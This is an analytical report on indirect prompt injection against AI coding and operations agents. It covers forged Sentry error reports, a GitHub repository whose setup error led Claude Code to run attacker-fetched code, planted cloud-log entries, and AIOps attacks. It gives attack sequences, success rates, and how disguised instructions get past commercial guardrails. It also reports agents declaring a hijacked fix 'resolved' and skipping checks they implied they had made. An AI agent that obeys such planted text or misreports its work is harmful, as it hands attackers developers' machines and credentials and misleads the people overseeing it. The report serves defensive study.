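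| Propelex | Consenting organisations in the tests | Success across those organisations |

If more than 100 agents acted and they were 85% of the agents tested, Tenet must have tested about 120, since

$$\frac{100}{0.85} \approx 118.$$

Alternatively, the 85% could come from a separate and possibly much smaller set of tests, as Callahan's first article implies. This is quite likely because the test program contacted Tenet only when it ran, so Tenet would have received nothing from an agent that read the false report and ignored it. At an outside company, Tenet could therefore count successes but not refusals, unless the company helped. It needed tests in which it could see both to calculate a success rate.

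The 85% figure is less precise if that set was small. The 95% Wilson confidence interval would be 64% to 95% for 17 successes in 20 attempts, and 77% to 90% for 100 successes in 118. Both intervals assume that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts with the same model, settings and false report are not. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that a single false report took over all the coding agents at the largest company affected, which is worth about $250 billion. If Tenet counted each of those agents, one company could account for many of the successes.

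Tenet's summary also leaves out the models, the permission settings and the terms on which organisations took part. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are agent frameworks, and results can vary enormously with the model they run, as they did in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model in Tenet's follow-up tests, which used logs from two other services, but names no model for the Sentry attack.

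Permission settings may matter even more. According to Propelex, the attack failed only when an agent happened to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If that is right, the 85% partly measures how many agents were allowed to run commands without asking. At a company that requires approval for every command, the rate would instead depend on how carefully developers read the requests.

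It is unclear whether the organisations consented to the tests. Propelex says they did, but Muncaster writes of "real-world targets", and Tenet's phrase "controlled testing" could fit either. Organisations that consented might have set up their agents for the test, or they might have let Tenet try the attack on developers who were not expecting it. If the organisations had not agreed, the tests would be better evidence of what happens in ordinary work, but Tenet would have run its code on other people's computers without permission.

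The basic finding holds despite these gaps. Tenet described a route from a public DSN to a developer's computer, and earlier experiments had found that models often follow instructions in tool results. The evidence for the percentage is much weaker than the evidence for the route, and a company should not use the percentage to estimate its own risk.

### Telling agents to ignore untrusted data

Callahan's first article quotes Tenet's claim that agents ran the code even when detailed system prompts and skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet concludes that a better prompt cannot fix the problem.

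Judging that conclusion requires the success rates with and without the warning. Tenet's description would fit agents that ran the code in 80% of attempts despite the warning, but also agents that ran it in 10%. Tenet's claim establishes that a warning does not reliably stop the attack, but a warning could still prevent many attacks. CPO Magazine goes further than Tenet and reports that warned agents would "always" run the code, which would be a higher rate than the 85% figure.

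Tenet seems to think such warnings have some value. It released agent-jackstop, a free set of configurations for Cursor and Claude Code that, among other measures, instructs the agent to treat tool output as untrusted.

Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, suggested in an interview with TechSpective (2026) that an agent that finds something resembling a real problem reasons its way to the fix and treats it as the result of its own investigation. On this account, the agent doesn't apply a warning about outside data because it no longer regards the fix as coming from outside. This explanation resembles Patel and Pai's implicit-authority hypothesis, and nobody has shown that either describes what happens inside the models.

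The warning may also have been hard to apply. Everything in a Sentry report from a browser is outside data, including the stack trace the agent needs to find the bug, so an agent that ignored all of it could not do what the developer had asked. Darinor concludes that an agent told to distrust Sentry would be useless, but a narrower rule is possible. The agent could use a report as evidence of where to look in the source code, but refuse to run any program the report recommends. Larkfield's developers would lose little, since the genuine report about the basket contains a file name and a line number but no advice.

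In Patel and Pai's tests, Codex refused to act on any of the false errors, but it had another way to finish the task. In Tenet's Sentry tests, the task was to deal with the false report itself, which could explain why the result was so different. The two teams also used different messages and possibly different models, so comparing their results cannot show how much the task mattered.

### Whether security tools could have caught it

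Tenet calls the attack an "Authorized Intent Chain" because each step used access that someone had granted. Sentry accepted an event from the holder of a valid DSN. The agent read the event through a connection the developer had set up and ran a command, as it often does. Tenet argues that firewalls, login systems and endpoint detection, which watches individual computers for signs of an attack, therefore had nothing to detect.

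The argument is sound for the early steps. The false report would not pass through a firewall in front of Larkfield's website, because the attacker sends it to Sentry. A login system would detect only the developer's usual account.

The argument is much weaker for the last steps, when an unfamiliar program starts on the developer's computer, looks for credentials and contacts a server that the company has never used. Security software can flag or block that behaviour regardless of who started the program. The word "authorized" is also ambiguous, because the developer had allowed the agent to run commands in general but had not chosen or known about this one.

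Tenet's recommendations depend on some of these steps being easy to stop. The main control in agent-jackstop blocks network connections except to approved addresses. According to Callahan, this prevents the agent from downloading the malicious program and the program from sending data out. In Coker, Tenet says that blocking outbound connections by default is enough to stop both. Many firewalls can enforce such a rule. Tenet's claim is therefore best understood as a claim about how companies usually configure their tools, since developers' computers often have broad internet access.

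The tests also did little to challenge detection software. Tenet's program sent back limited information, which Propelex says was labeled as responsible security research. A program that copied working keys and used them to log in elsewhere would have given defenders more to notice. Tenet's summary does not name the products that missed the attack, and Tenet would have learned of an alert at an outside company only if that company had told it.

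CPO Magazine reports that sandboxing did not stop agents from acting on the false reports. A sandbox does not affect how the model interprets text, so an agent inside one can still be fooled. The sandbox does determine what the program could then read or send. An attacker would get very little from a sandbox with no credentials or network access, but sandboxing would hardly help if the sandbox shared the developer's files and internet connection.

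Tenet has a commercial reason to doubt other defences. It concludes in its post that "the only place left to catch it is at the agent's runtime", meaning while the agent is working. A Tenet product sheet advertises a sensor that runs inside the agent's process and a kill switch that cuts off the agent's access. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the startup came out of stealth in June, the same month it published the attack. Such a sensor may work well, but Tenet's research does not compare it with a network rule, a sandbox or an approval step.

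### Who should fix the flaw

Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June. According to Callahan's first article, Sentry's leaders acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, which they called "technically not defensible". By 12 June Sentry had added a filter that blocked one string from Tenet's test.

This account of Sentry's response comes from Tenet. Darinor pointed out on 15 June that Sentry had issued no statement of its own, and the August articles by Coker, SC Media and SecurityWeek quote Tenet but nobody from Sentry. In October, Sentry's documentation still described DSNs as safe to publish and false events as rare.

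Propelex takes "not defensible" to refer to the point where Sentry receives reports, and adds that Sentry left the problem to the companies that make the models. On that reading, Sentry has a strong case, because genuine reports come from the browsers of people neither Sentry nor its customer knows. If Sentry required a login, Larkfield would stop hearing about crashes from most of its visitors. A filter cannot solve the problem either, because it looks for wording from past attacks.

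Tenet largely agrees that the cause lies elsewhere, describing the failure to distinguish data from instructions as "a limitation of the models themselves". But in the same post, it also identifies an architectural flaw where Sentry's intake of events meets its MCP server, which Sentry controls. The server could mark which text came from the sender and prevent that text from imitating the layout of Sentry's own advice. A model might still obey a clearly labeled instruction, but this change would directly address what Tenet considers the reason the attack succeeded, which is that agents could not tell the false advice from real advice.

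Tenet's follow-up research in August weakened Sentry's position further. Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses errors. As SC Media explains, when Cursor asked Sentry's MCP server about a false report, Seer read the report first and returned the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor accepted this advice from Sentry's own software and ran the program. A label on the original report would have helped only if Seer had preserved it. Sentry can decide what Seer is allowed to recommend, even if it cannot keep false reports out.

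The makers of coding agents have at least as much control. They decide whether an agent asks before it runs a downloaded program, and what a sandbox blocks by default. Sternberg told TechSpective that Anthropic cannot secure every conversation alone because it doesn't know enough about each business. A new software package may be routine at one company and alarming at another. Sentry cannot see what a customer's agent does with a report after it leaves Sentry's servers. Sternberg compares this to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had agreed on who was responsible for which part of security.

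The comparison places much of the responsibility on the customer, who chose to connect Sentry to an agent that can run commands and is the only party able to see both. Sternberg advises companies to list where their agents work and which of their tools bring in public data, then examine those tools first. This is practical for a company with a security team, but an independent developer who followed the instructions for connecting Sentry to Claude Code might reasonably have assumed that two well-known companies had already considered the combination.

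Callahan reports that nobody assigned the attack a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software vulnerability. CVE numbers usually refer to a flaw in a particular product, which its developer can fix in a new version. Tenet also found such a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, where a network check accepted an access token from an attacker's own account. Anthropic fixed it before Tenet's talk in August. The August articles quote no reply from Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor's developer about the Sentry attack.

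According to Security Arsenal, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team customers in August, so the agent now asks for approval less often as it works through a series of actions. Tenet's June figures predate this change and don't measure how the new default would perform against a false report. Developers can still choose stricter settings, but they now have to turn on approval for each command themselves.

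## The repository whose error message told Claude Code what to run

On 25 June 2026, 0DIN published a demonstration that used a real error, unlike the attack on Sentry's customers, which depended on a forged error report. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* describes 0DIN as Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI, meaning it rewards people who report flaws. In the demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a clean-looking software project. The agent hit a routine error and ran the step the error message recommended, which gave an attacker control of the developer's computer.

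### The sequence

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe a project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Its setup notes listed two steps: install some packages, then initialise the program once before using it. Many honest programs need a first-time step like this. The demonstration went as follows:

1. The developer gave Claude Code the link and asked it to get the project running.
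2. Claude Code read the notes and installed the packages.
3. It tried to use the program, which stopped with an error. The error explained that the program had not been initialised and gave the command for doing so.
4. Claude Code ran that command as a routine repair.
5. The command started a setup script, which fetched text from a source outside the repository and ran it as a further command. The attacker controlled that source.
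6. The fetched command opened a connection through which the attacker could operate the computer.

The developer saw only two lines of output, ending with a message that the environment was ready. The attacker now had the developer's user account, including any passwords and keys stored in its settings, and could install a way to return later. The attacker could also replace the fetched text at any time without changing the project.

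### An accurate error

The error contained no hostile text. The program did need initialising, and the error gave the right command for it, whereas the error from CyberArk's calculator was false.

Some coverage blurs this difference. TechRadar's *'Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this'* calls the error "fake". SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* refers to hidden prompts, but also reports that the repository contained no malicious instructions. A filter might have caught a fake error or a hidden prompt, but one that looks for suspicious wording would have found nothing here, because legitimate programs print the same kind of message.

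Xu and Wu's filter, which deletes every suggested next step, would probably have removed the command from this error. But Claude Code had already read the same command in the setup notes, and the rest of the error would still have shown what was missing.

Hall and Engelbrecht call the attack indirect prompt injection, and it fits the definition. Planted instructions usually divert an agent from the user's task, but Claude Code was doing what the developer had asked. So a check on whether each action served the user's request could have approved every command the agent chose.

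Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that the repository contained no malicious code is more debatable. The hostile command was stored elsewhere, but the repository's setup script ran whatever text it received from outside. A careful reviewer could have objected to that without knowing what the text would be. Hall and Engelbrecht also write that no scanner would ever catch the attack, but they report no scanner tests. Claude Code could have read the script before running it, but they do not report whether it did.

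### Why the setup notes mattered

Other coding agents have refused to follow an error's advice when the project's documentation did not support it. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked nine combinations of agent framework and model to set up projects that contained traps, two of which are relevant here.

In one, an error recommended installing a package that neither the setup notes nor the project's list of requirements mentioned. In the other, the notes insisted on a setup command that redirected the package installer to an attacker's source. The table shows how often the agents avoided or flagged each trap before installing anything:

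| Agent and model | Package named only in an error | Setup command required by the notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Codex, three GPT models | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
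| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The agents caught the first trap in all 90 runs and the second in 30 of 90. In the transcripts, they gave two reasons for refusing the package: the instruction to install it appeared only in an error, and the project already contained the supposedly missing component.

Neither reason applied to 0DIN's project, where the notes listed the same step as the error message and the program would not work without it. This could explain why Claude Code complied, but nobody has tested it by changing only whether the notes match the error message in the same project.

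The perfect score for the first trap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in many of the Codex runs the program found its own copy of the component and the error never appeared. Agents do sometimes trust what a program prints. In *CARI* (2026), attacks through text that agents encountered while running software succeeded in 58.7% of attempts against Claude Code with an older model, Sonnet 4.5.

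### The objection that this is ordinary malware

A person who followed the setup notes would have run the same command and lost control of the computer. One could therefore argue that 0DIN demonstrated ordinary malware disguised as a useful project, and that the AI agent was incidental.

People fall for such disguises. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment from before coding agents existed, in which packages with deliberately misleading names were installed 45,334 times in two weeks. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* reports a campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories with more than 14 million recorded downloads. Not all of those downloads caused infections, and the campaign targeted agents as well as people.

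The objection is right that the setup script would have worked the same way whether a person or an agent started it. Running a stranger's code on an isolated machine, the usual precaution, would have limited the damage in either case. But an agent could make such an attack more likely to succeed.

One reason is that an agent removes the brief pause before a command runs. Bagmar and Saraf argue that this pause gives developers some protection, because they may notice an unfamiliar address or misspelled name. The command in 0DIN's project looked normal, though, so a pause would have helped only a developer who used it to open the setup script.

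Speed may matter more because it makes unfamiliar projects easier to try. A developer who can delegate setup in one sentence will probably try more projects and read less of each, though neither study measured this.

The agent's permissions are a weaker reply to the objection. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) emphasises the danger of agents that work with a developer's full permissions, but a developer who ran the command would have had the same permissions. However, a company can restrict an agent more easily than it can restrict a developer. eWeek suggests considering a limited account for the agent, which could leave out the keys that the developer needs for other work.

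The agent also removes a chance for human judgment. A developer might be suspicious of a link from a stranger offering a job, for example, but an agent given only the link lacks that context.

People often approve commands without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic also paid for a study that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught it. The detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

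The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to support asking users for approval less often. Even so, 0DIN's command looked much more harmless than the ones in the study, so an approval prompt would probably have stopped few developers.

An agent could be safer than a person if it used its speed to inspect the project first. In some of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded a suspect package without installing it, read its code and refused to continue. But agents do not do this reliably. In another case, an agent installed a package with a misspelled name, and when someone later asked whether it had verified the package, it listed the checks it had skipped.

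A developer who knows that an agent can check the setup script may assume that it has, while someone who follows the setup notes themselves at least knows that nobody has checked it.

### What one demonstration establishes

0DIN showed that the attack can work against Claude Code. Hall and Engelbrecht do not report how many times they tried it, which model Claude Code was running or what permissions it had. The model could matter a great deal, as it did in Bagmar and Saraf's test of the required setup command.

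*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a related study, tested repositories in which an attacker had planted instructions. When the user asked the agent to prepare the project's environment, the attack succeeded in 5.6% of attempts against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 25% against Codex with GPT-5.5. A vaguer request with typing errors raised the rates to 14.3% and 32.5%. These attacks differed from 0DIN's, so the rates don't estimate how often 0DIN's would succeed, but they show that an attack that works once can still fail most of the time.

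It is also unclear whether the developer had to approve anything. Hall and Engelbrecht write that there was no "suspicious command anyone had to approve". This could mean that Claude Code showed no approval prompt, or that it showed one for a command that looked harmless.

An agent that ran the step without asking would not have been unusual. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users in June had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad.

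The demonstration does not show how much the error message influenced Claude Code. It had already read about the required step in the notes, and might have gone back to them if the program had failed without an explanation. 0DIN would have needed to repeat the test with a less helpful message to measure that influence.

Some reports claim more than 0DIN showed. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* says almost every agent is susceptible, but 0DIN tested only one. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* classifies the demonstration as an incident that directly harmed developers, although 0DIN reported no victims. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official view.

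### 0DIN's advice and Anthropic's position

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will really run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script fetches. Suppose a developer at Larkfield Books asked an agent to try a stranger's stock-forecasting project. A notice based on this advice might look like this:

```
This setup step will:
  - start a script included in the project
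  - fetch text from a source outside the project
  - run that text as a command

The fetched text is not part of the project and can change.
```

An agent can supply the first line by reading the project's files. Showing the fetched text is harder, because the attacker can change it after the agent displays it but before the script runs. The agent would have to save the text it displayed and make sure the script used only that copy.

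Hall and Engelbrecht also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, regardless of what an AI tool recommends.

Neither 0DIN's post nor the articles in SecurityWeek and TechRadar include a reply from Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Anthropic had declined a related report by the security firm Adversa AI in May because it considers a user who chooses to trust a folder to have consented to everything the project contains.

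That reasoning would cover 0DIN's setup script, which came with the project, but it may not cover the hostile command, which came from elsewhere. 0DIN does not report whether Claude Code asked the developer to trust the folder.

Anthropic's security documentation advises users to review commands before approving them and to run scripts in virtual machines, which are isolated from the rest of the computer. It warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". In this case, a virtual machine would have helped more than reviewing the command, because a reviewer would have seen little suspicious in it.

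Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user, might also have blocked the step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists running code from external repositories among the actions the mode's default rules are meant to stop. But the second model also considers what the user has authorised, and this developer had asked Claude Code to get the project running.

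Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu was speaking about attacks in general, and neither Anthropic nor 0DIN has reported testing this project in auto mode.

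## Planted instructions in cloud logs and telemetry

Operations agents investigate faults in running systems, and some also repair them. They rely on the systems' own logs, which contain text that customers typed, so an attacker may need only to fill in a form to reach an agent. By contrast, 0DIN's attack needed a developer who would try a stranger's project, and the fake reports to Sentry needed a key from the victim's website.

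### How a customer's text gets into an error log

Suppose a Larkfield customer has a gift voucher but can't find its code, and types a description into the code box instead. The lookup fails, and the shop's software writes this to its log:

```
ERROR  checkout  InvalidVoucher
  no voucher with code "the blue one my aunt sent me"
  page:     /basket
  browser:  Firefox on Windows
```

Larkfield's developers wrote the error message, but the customer supplied the text in quotation marks, and the customer's computer supplied the browser line. An agent that later investigates failed vouchers receives all of this text in one tool result. An attacker would enter a false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair in the same box the customer used.

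The log keeps the customer's text because a developer needs the failed value to work out why a lookup failed. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack*, a test of AI agents that debug cloud systems, that an attacker therefore needs no special access. Any user who can cause an error can usually get text into the log.

Attackers tampered with logs long before AI agents existed. In log injection, an intruder forges or truncates log entries to hide a break-in, and companies respond by checking that input cannot break the log's format. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues write in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, that such checks do not stop text aimed at an agent, because that text leaves the format intact.

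Gemini Cloud Assist, which answers customers' questions about their Google Cloud systems, followed instructions planted in logs. The security company Tenable reported the flaw to Google in December 2024. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) explains that an attacker could put the instructions in the text a browser sends to identify itself. The assistant would then read them when a user asked a routine question about recent activity. Its answer could include a convincing link to a fraudulent page, and the user would see the planted text only by opening an extra panel of details.

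Google had fixed the problem by March 2025. Its log summaries no longer turn text into clickable links, so users see the full address. This makes a false link easier to notice but does not stop the assistant from reading or repeating planted text.

### What eight models did with planted log entries

Shah wrote 42 entries and stored them in real Amazon cloud services, among realistic content. Ten were harmless. The other 32 contained commands that would give an account more privileges, steal data, change settings, create resources or, in six cases, run the attacker's code. Some of the 32 were crude announcements of a system override. Others imitated a company's repair procedures, with invented reference numbers, or split the command across several lines.

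Each model could read the entries and issue commands, but the test software intercepted every command instead of running it. Shah used three prompts. The first told the model it could investigate and fix problems. The second added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes. The third ordered it to carry out fixes directly. Shah ran five trials per entry, which gave each model 160 attack trials and 50 harmless ones under each prompt.

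A trial ended at the first dangerous command, which the software identified by matching text patterns. The table shows the results with the first prompt:

| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any dangerous command, attack entries | Issued any dangerous command, harmless entries | Detected the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
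| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Six of the eight models issued at least one command that would have run the attacker's code. Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials each, while the two Claude models never did under any of the three prompts.

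Disguising the instructions made a large difference. GPT-4o did not follow one of the crude entries in any of five trials, but it followed an entry that cited an invented procedure in all five. Devstral's stated reason for following one entry was "The resolution is documented in the logs." That would often be a sensible reason, because genuine incident reports record how someone fixed a fault.

Telling the models not to carry out fixes worked well for most. Llama's rate of issuing the planted command fell from 86.2% to 30.0%, Gemini's from 53.8% to 1.9% and GPT-4o's from 52.5% to zero. No other model exceeded 0.6%, or one trial in 160. The instruction also eliminated dangerous commands on the harmless entries.

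Shah's instruction ruled out repairs altogether, so it is easier to follow than a warning about untrusted data, which requires the agent to judge which text to trust. This may explain the apparent conflict with Tenet's report that coding agents ran an attacker's code despite such warnings. But a company that uses Shah's instruction gives up the automatic repairs for which it might have wanted the agent.

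On the six entries that would run the attacker's code, the order to carry out fixes raised GPT-4o's compliance from 22 to 28 of 30 trials but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19. Llama also issued fewer dangerous commands on harmless entries when given the order, and Shah does not explain why.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

Noticing an attack does not always stop a model from obeying it, and a model can also fail to follow an attack it never noticed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection rate of the eight models, yet it issued the planted command in 14 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected fewer attacks but never issued the planted command. Devstral detected only 16 attacks and issued the planted command in 25 of its 160 trials. In at least 119 trials it neither detected the attack nor issued the command, and it may have chosen a different repair in those cases.

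Shah argues that detecting an attack and resisting it are distinct abilities because Sonnet detected attacks in 115 of 160 trials and still issued dangerous commands in 31. Those totals do not prove the point, since all 31 could be among the 45 trials in which Sonnet detected no attack.

One case with Gemini is more direct evidence. Gemini identified an entry as suspicious and removed the web address that the planted command would have sent data to. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a production system. Patel and Pai had seen similar behaviour from GPT-5.5 with false tool errors. An agent that detects the attack still has a fault to repair, and it may accept part of the attacker's account of it.

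Opus issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of trials with harmless entries, so the attack had no visible effect on the overall rate. It did influence which commands Opus chose, since 14 of the 25 dangerous commands in the attack trials were the planted ones.

Some of the harmless entries described past incidents and the repairs that fixed them. Shah included these to test whether models would repeat old repairs, which can be dangerous even without an attacker. Opus's nine dangerous commands in response to harmless entries could have come from as few as two of those entries.

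Sonnet's figures do suggest an effect, since it issued dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and none of 50 harmless ones. If the attacks had made no difference and every trial were independent, the probability that all 31 would fall among the attack trials is

$$\binom{160}{31}\Big/\binom{210}{31}\approx 0.0001.$$

However, five trials with the same entry are not really independent. If the 31 commands came from only seven entries, the fewest possible, all seven would be attack entries by chance about 12% of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many entries produced the commands, which Shah does not report.

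Shah says Sonnet devised its dangerous commands itself while investigating or repairing the fault. Some may have been sensible, since the pattern matching counted any change to permissions as dangerous and would probably have included a command that reversed an attacker's change.

### The same model at 0% and 90%

In August, Tenet reported a 90% success rate against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never issued a planted command in Shah's tests. This attack used logs from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. According to SecurityWeek, when Cloudflare's firewall blocked the attacker's request, it recorded the request word for word in the log.

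When someone asked an agent to review the blocked request, the agent changed the DNS records for the company's website, which would have sent visitors to a server the attacker chose. The agent reported the issue as resolved.

Shah's study counted only exact copies of the planted command, whereas Tenet's counted attacks that worked. Shah's trials also ended at the first dangerous command, so they cannot show whether Sonnet would have issued the planted one later. Tenet ran the model inside Claude Code, while Shah used simpler software.

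How the researchers developed the attacks may matter more. Shah wrote the entries by hand and did not revise them for each model, and so measured how models respond to a fixed set of attempts. Tenet reports that it used one AI agent to devise an attack on another, and that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. If the Cloudflare text came from that process, Tenet measured what a persistent attacker can achieve, and a model's 0% on Shah's fixed set is weak evidence that it is safe.

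Tenet's figure may also be imprecise, because "9 times out of 10" could describe only ten attempts. In that case the 95% Wilson interval would run from 60% to 98%. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable, six of them in the Fortune 500. The agent in the demonstration was able to redirect the website only because it had permission to change Cloudflare settings as well as read them.

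LogJack's other limitations could bias its results in either direction. Shah did not test any commercial debugging agents, and agents with narrower tools than those in the test software would do less damage. Nobody has validated the patterns used to classify commands as dangerous, and Shah suggests that a language model might classify the commands better. The tests took place in April 2026, and newer models may respond differently.

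### False explanations for a real alert

Pasquini and colleagues tested agents for AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. A monitoring system raises an alert, and the agent searches the telemetry for the cause and submits a repair. The attack exploits each stage of that routine:

1. The attacker studies the target's public website to learn roughly what software it runs.
2. The attacker sends requests that will fail, with false text in the parts that the application is likely to record.
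3. The failures trigger an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent looks for the cause of the failures, finds the attacker's explanation and adopts the repair that comes with it.

The attacker causes real errors in the third step. The agent therefore has a problem to explain, and the planted text contains an explanation that fits.

The paper calls this "adversarial reward-hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut. The text appears to complete the agent's task, whereas a typical prompt injection contains a request to abandon it.

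The researchers used three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. In each, they tried to make the agent install software from a malicious source, return to an older version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. They tested two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran each of the 36 combinations of application, goal, design and model five times.

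The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, which more often detected that the planted text did not belong in a log. By application, the rate ranged from 97% for the social network to 82% for the hotel service, which logged outsiders' text only within URLs, where the encoding garbled it.

Few of the attacks failed because the agent recognised them. The paper analyses 20 failed trials, two more than its success rate implies. The agent identified the planted text as malicious in about four of them. In the others, the text never reached the agent, or the agent mostly or completely ignored it.

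A separate test shows how much the wording mattered. The researchers replaced their text with ten standard prompt injections, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and tried each one three times on the combination that was easiest to attack. None worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of these trials and ignored it in most of the rest. Shah's results fit this pattern, since GPT-4o refused the crude entry and followed the disguised one.

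The attack can work even if the attacker doesn't trigger an alert. When the agents checked the system on a schedule instead, it succeeded in 11 of 15 trials that used GPT-4.1 and the agent design that had been harder to mislead.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair, so the 90% measures bad recommendations, not break-ins. Another language model judged whether the two matched. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes, though a sample that small could miss an error rate of 10%.

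If an engineer had to approve each repair, the attack would also have to convince the engineer. The agents sometimes made that easier. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to the false explanation. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct.

### Why filters missed the planted text

Both teams also tested guardrails, including some that cloud companies sell to detect prompt injection. The filters caught almost nothing:

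| Guardrail | Study | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | Shah | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | Shah | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | Shah | 1 of 32, with one false alarm |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Pasquini and colleagues | None |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | Pasquini and colleagues | None |
| DataSentinel, a research system | Pasquini and colleagues | 15% |

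Shah also included Amazon's Bedrock guardrail, which failed because it does not inspect tool results. The failure is mainly evidence of where a company can use the guardrail, rather than of how well it recognises an attack.

Shah attributes the failures to the log format. All the guardrails detected the same planted text when it appeared on its own, and Shah suggests that the surrounding timestamps, service names and error messages made it look like ordinary operational text. Pasquini and colleagues instead point to the meaning of the text, which describes a fault and recommends a repair, unlike a standard prompt injection.

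Both explanations could be right, and they suggest different remedies. If the format is the problem, a company could extract each outsider's text from the log and scan it separately, but that would not help much if the text itself reads like reasonable advice. Pasquini and colleagues tested every line separately but did not remove the log formatting, so their results cannot show whether the format is the problem.

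Checking the agent's proposed commands is more promising. Shah reports that the guardrails caught some dangerous commands because they contain recognisable patterns, but gives no rates. A rule could let an agent read freely, block changes to permissions and require approval for all other changes. Such a rule works even if nobody has detected the attack. Google told Shah that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its reward programme, so outside researchers have less incentive to report them.

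### Replacing customers' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing outsiders' text before the agent reads the log. Their software, AIOpsShield, first sends a harmless marker word through every input it can find on the company's application. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to identify which parts of which entries an outsider can write. It uses these results to build templates, which a person should check.

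When the agent later requests a log, the software replaces the text in those parts with labels. Larkfield's voucher error would become:

```
ERROR  checkout  InvalidVoucher
  no voucher with code "Voucher#12"
  page:     /basket
  browser:  Browser#4
```

The same text always gets the same label, so an agent can still tell that one customer or one browser caused a hundred errors. The original log stays unchanged for engineers.

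The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. The researchers repeated their earlier attacks with AIOpsShield in place and none succeeded, but those attacks were not designed to get past the templates. The defence also depends on finding every input that reaches the log, and a new version of the application may log new inputs. The paper argues that defenders have the advantage here because they can read their own source code.

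An extended version of the paper, *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025), states that the software "would prevent any form of untrusted input" by outside users from appearing in telemetry. The conference version says the software "would potentially" do so, and acknowledges that some logs may not have enough structure for templates to work.

The researchers also tested whether the labels impaired the agent's normal work. Without an attack, it solved 18 of 36 test runs with the original logs and 17 of 36 with the labels. They conclude that the loss is insignificant, but the test was weak. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not show any loss.

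All 12 tasks also involved one of two faults, a misconfigured network port or a missing database user, and neither depended on what a visitor had typed. If Larkfield's checkout failed for every customer with an apostrophe in their name, the labels would hide the apostrophes and the agent would lose the best clue to the bug. It would lose even more in an error tracker such as Sentry, where the whole report comes from outside.

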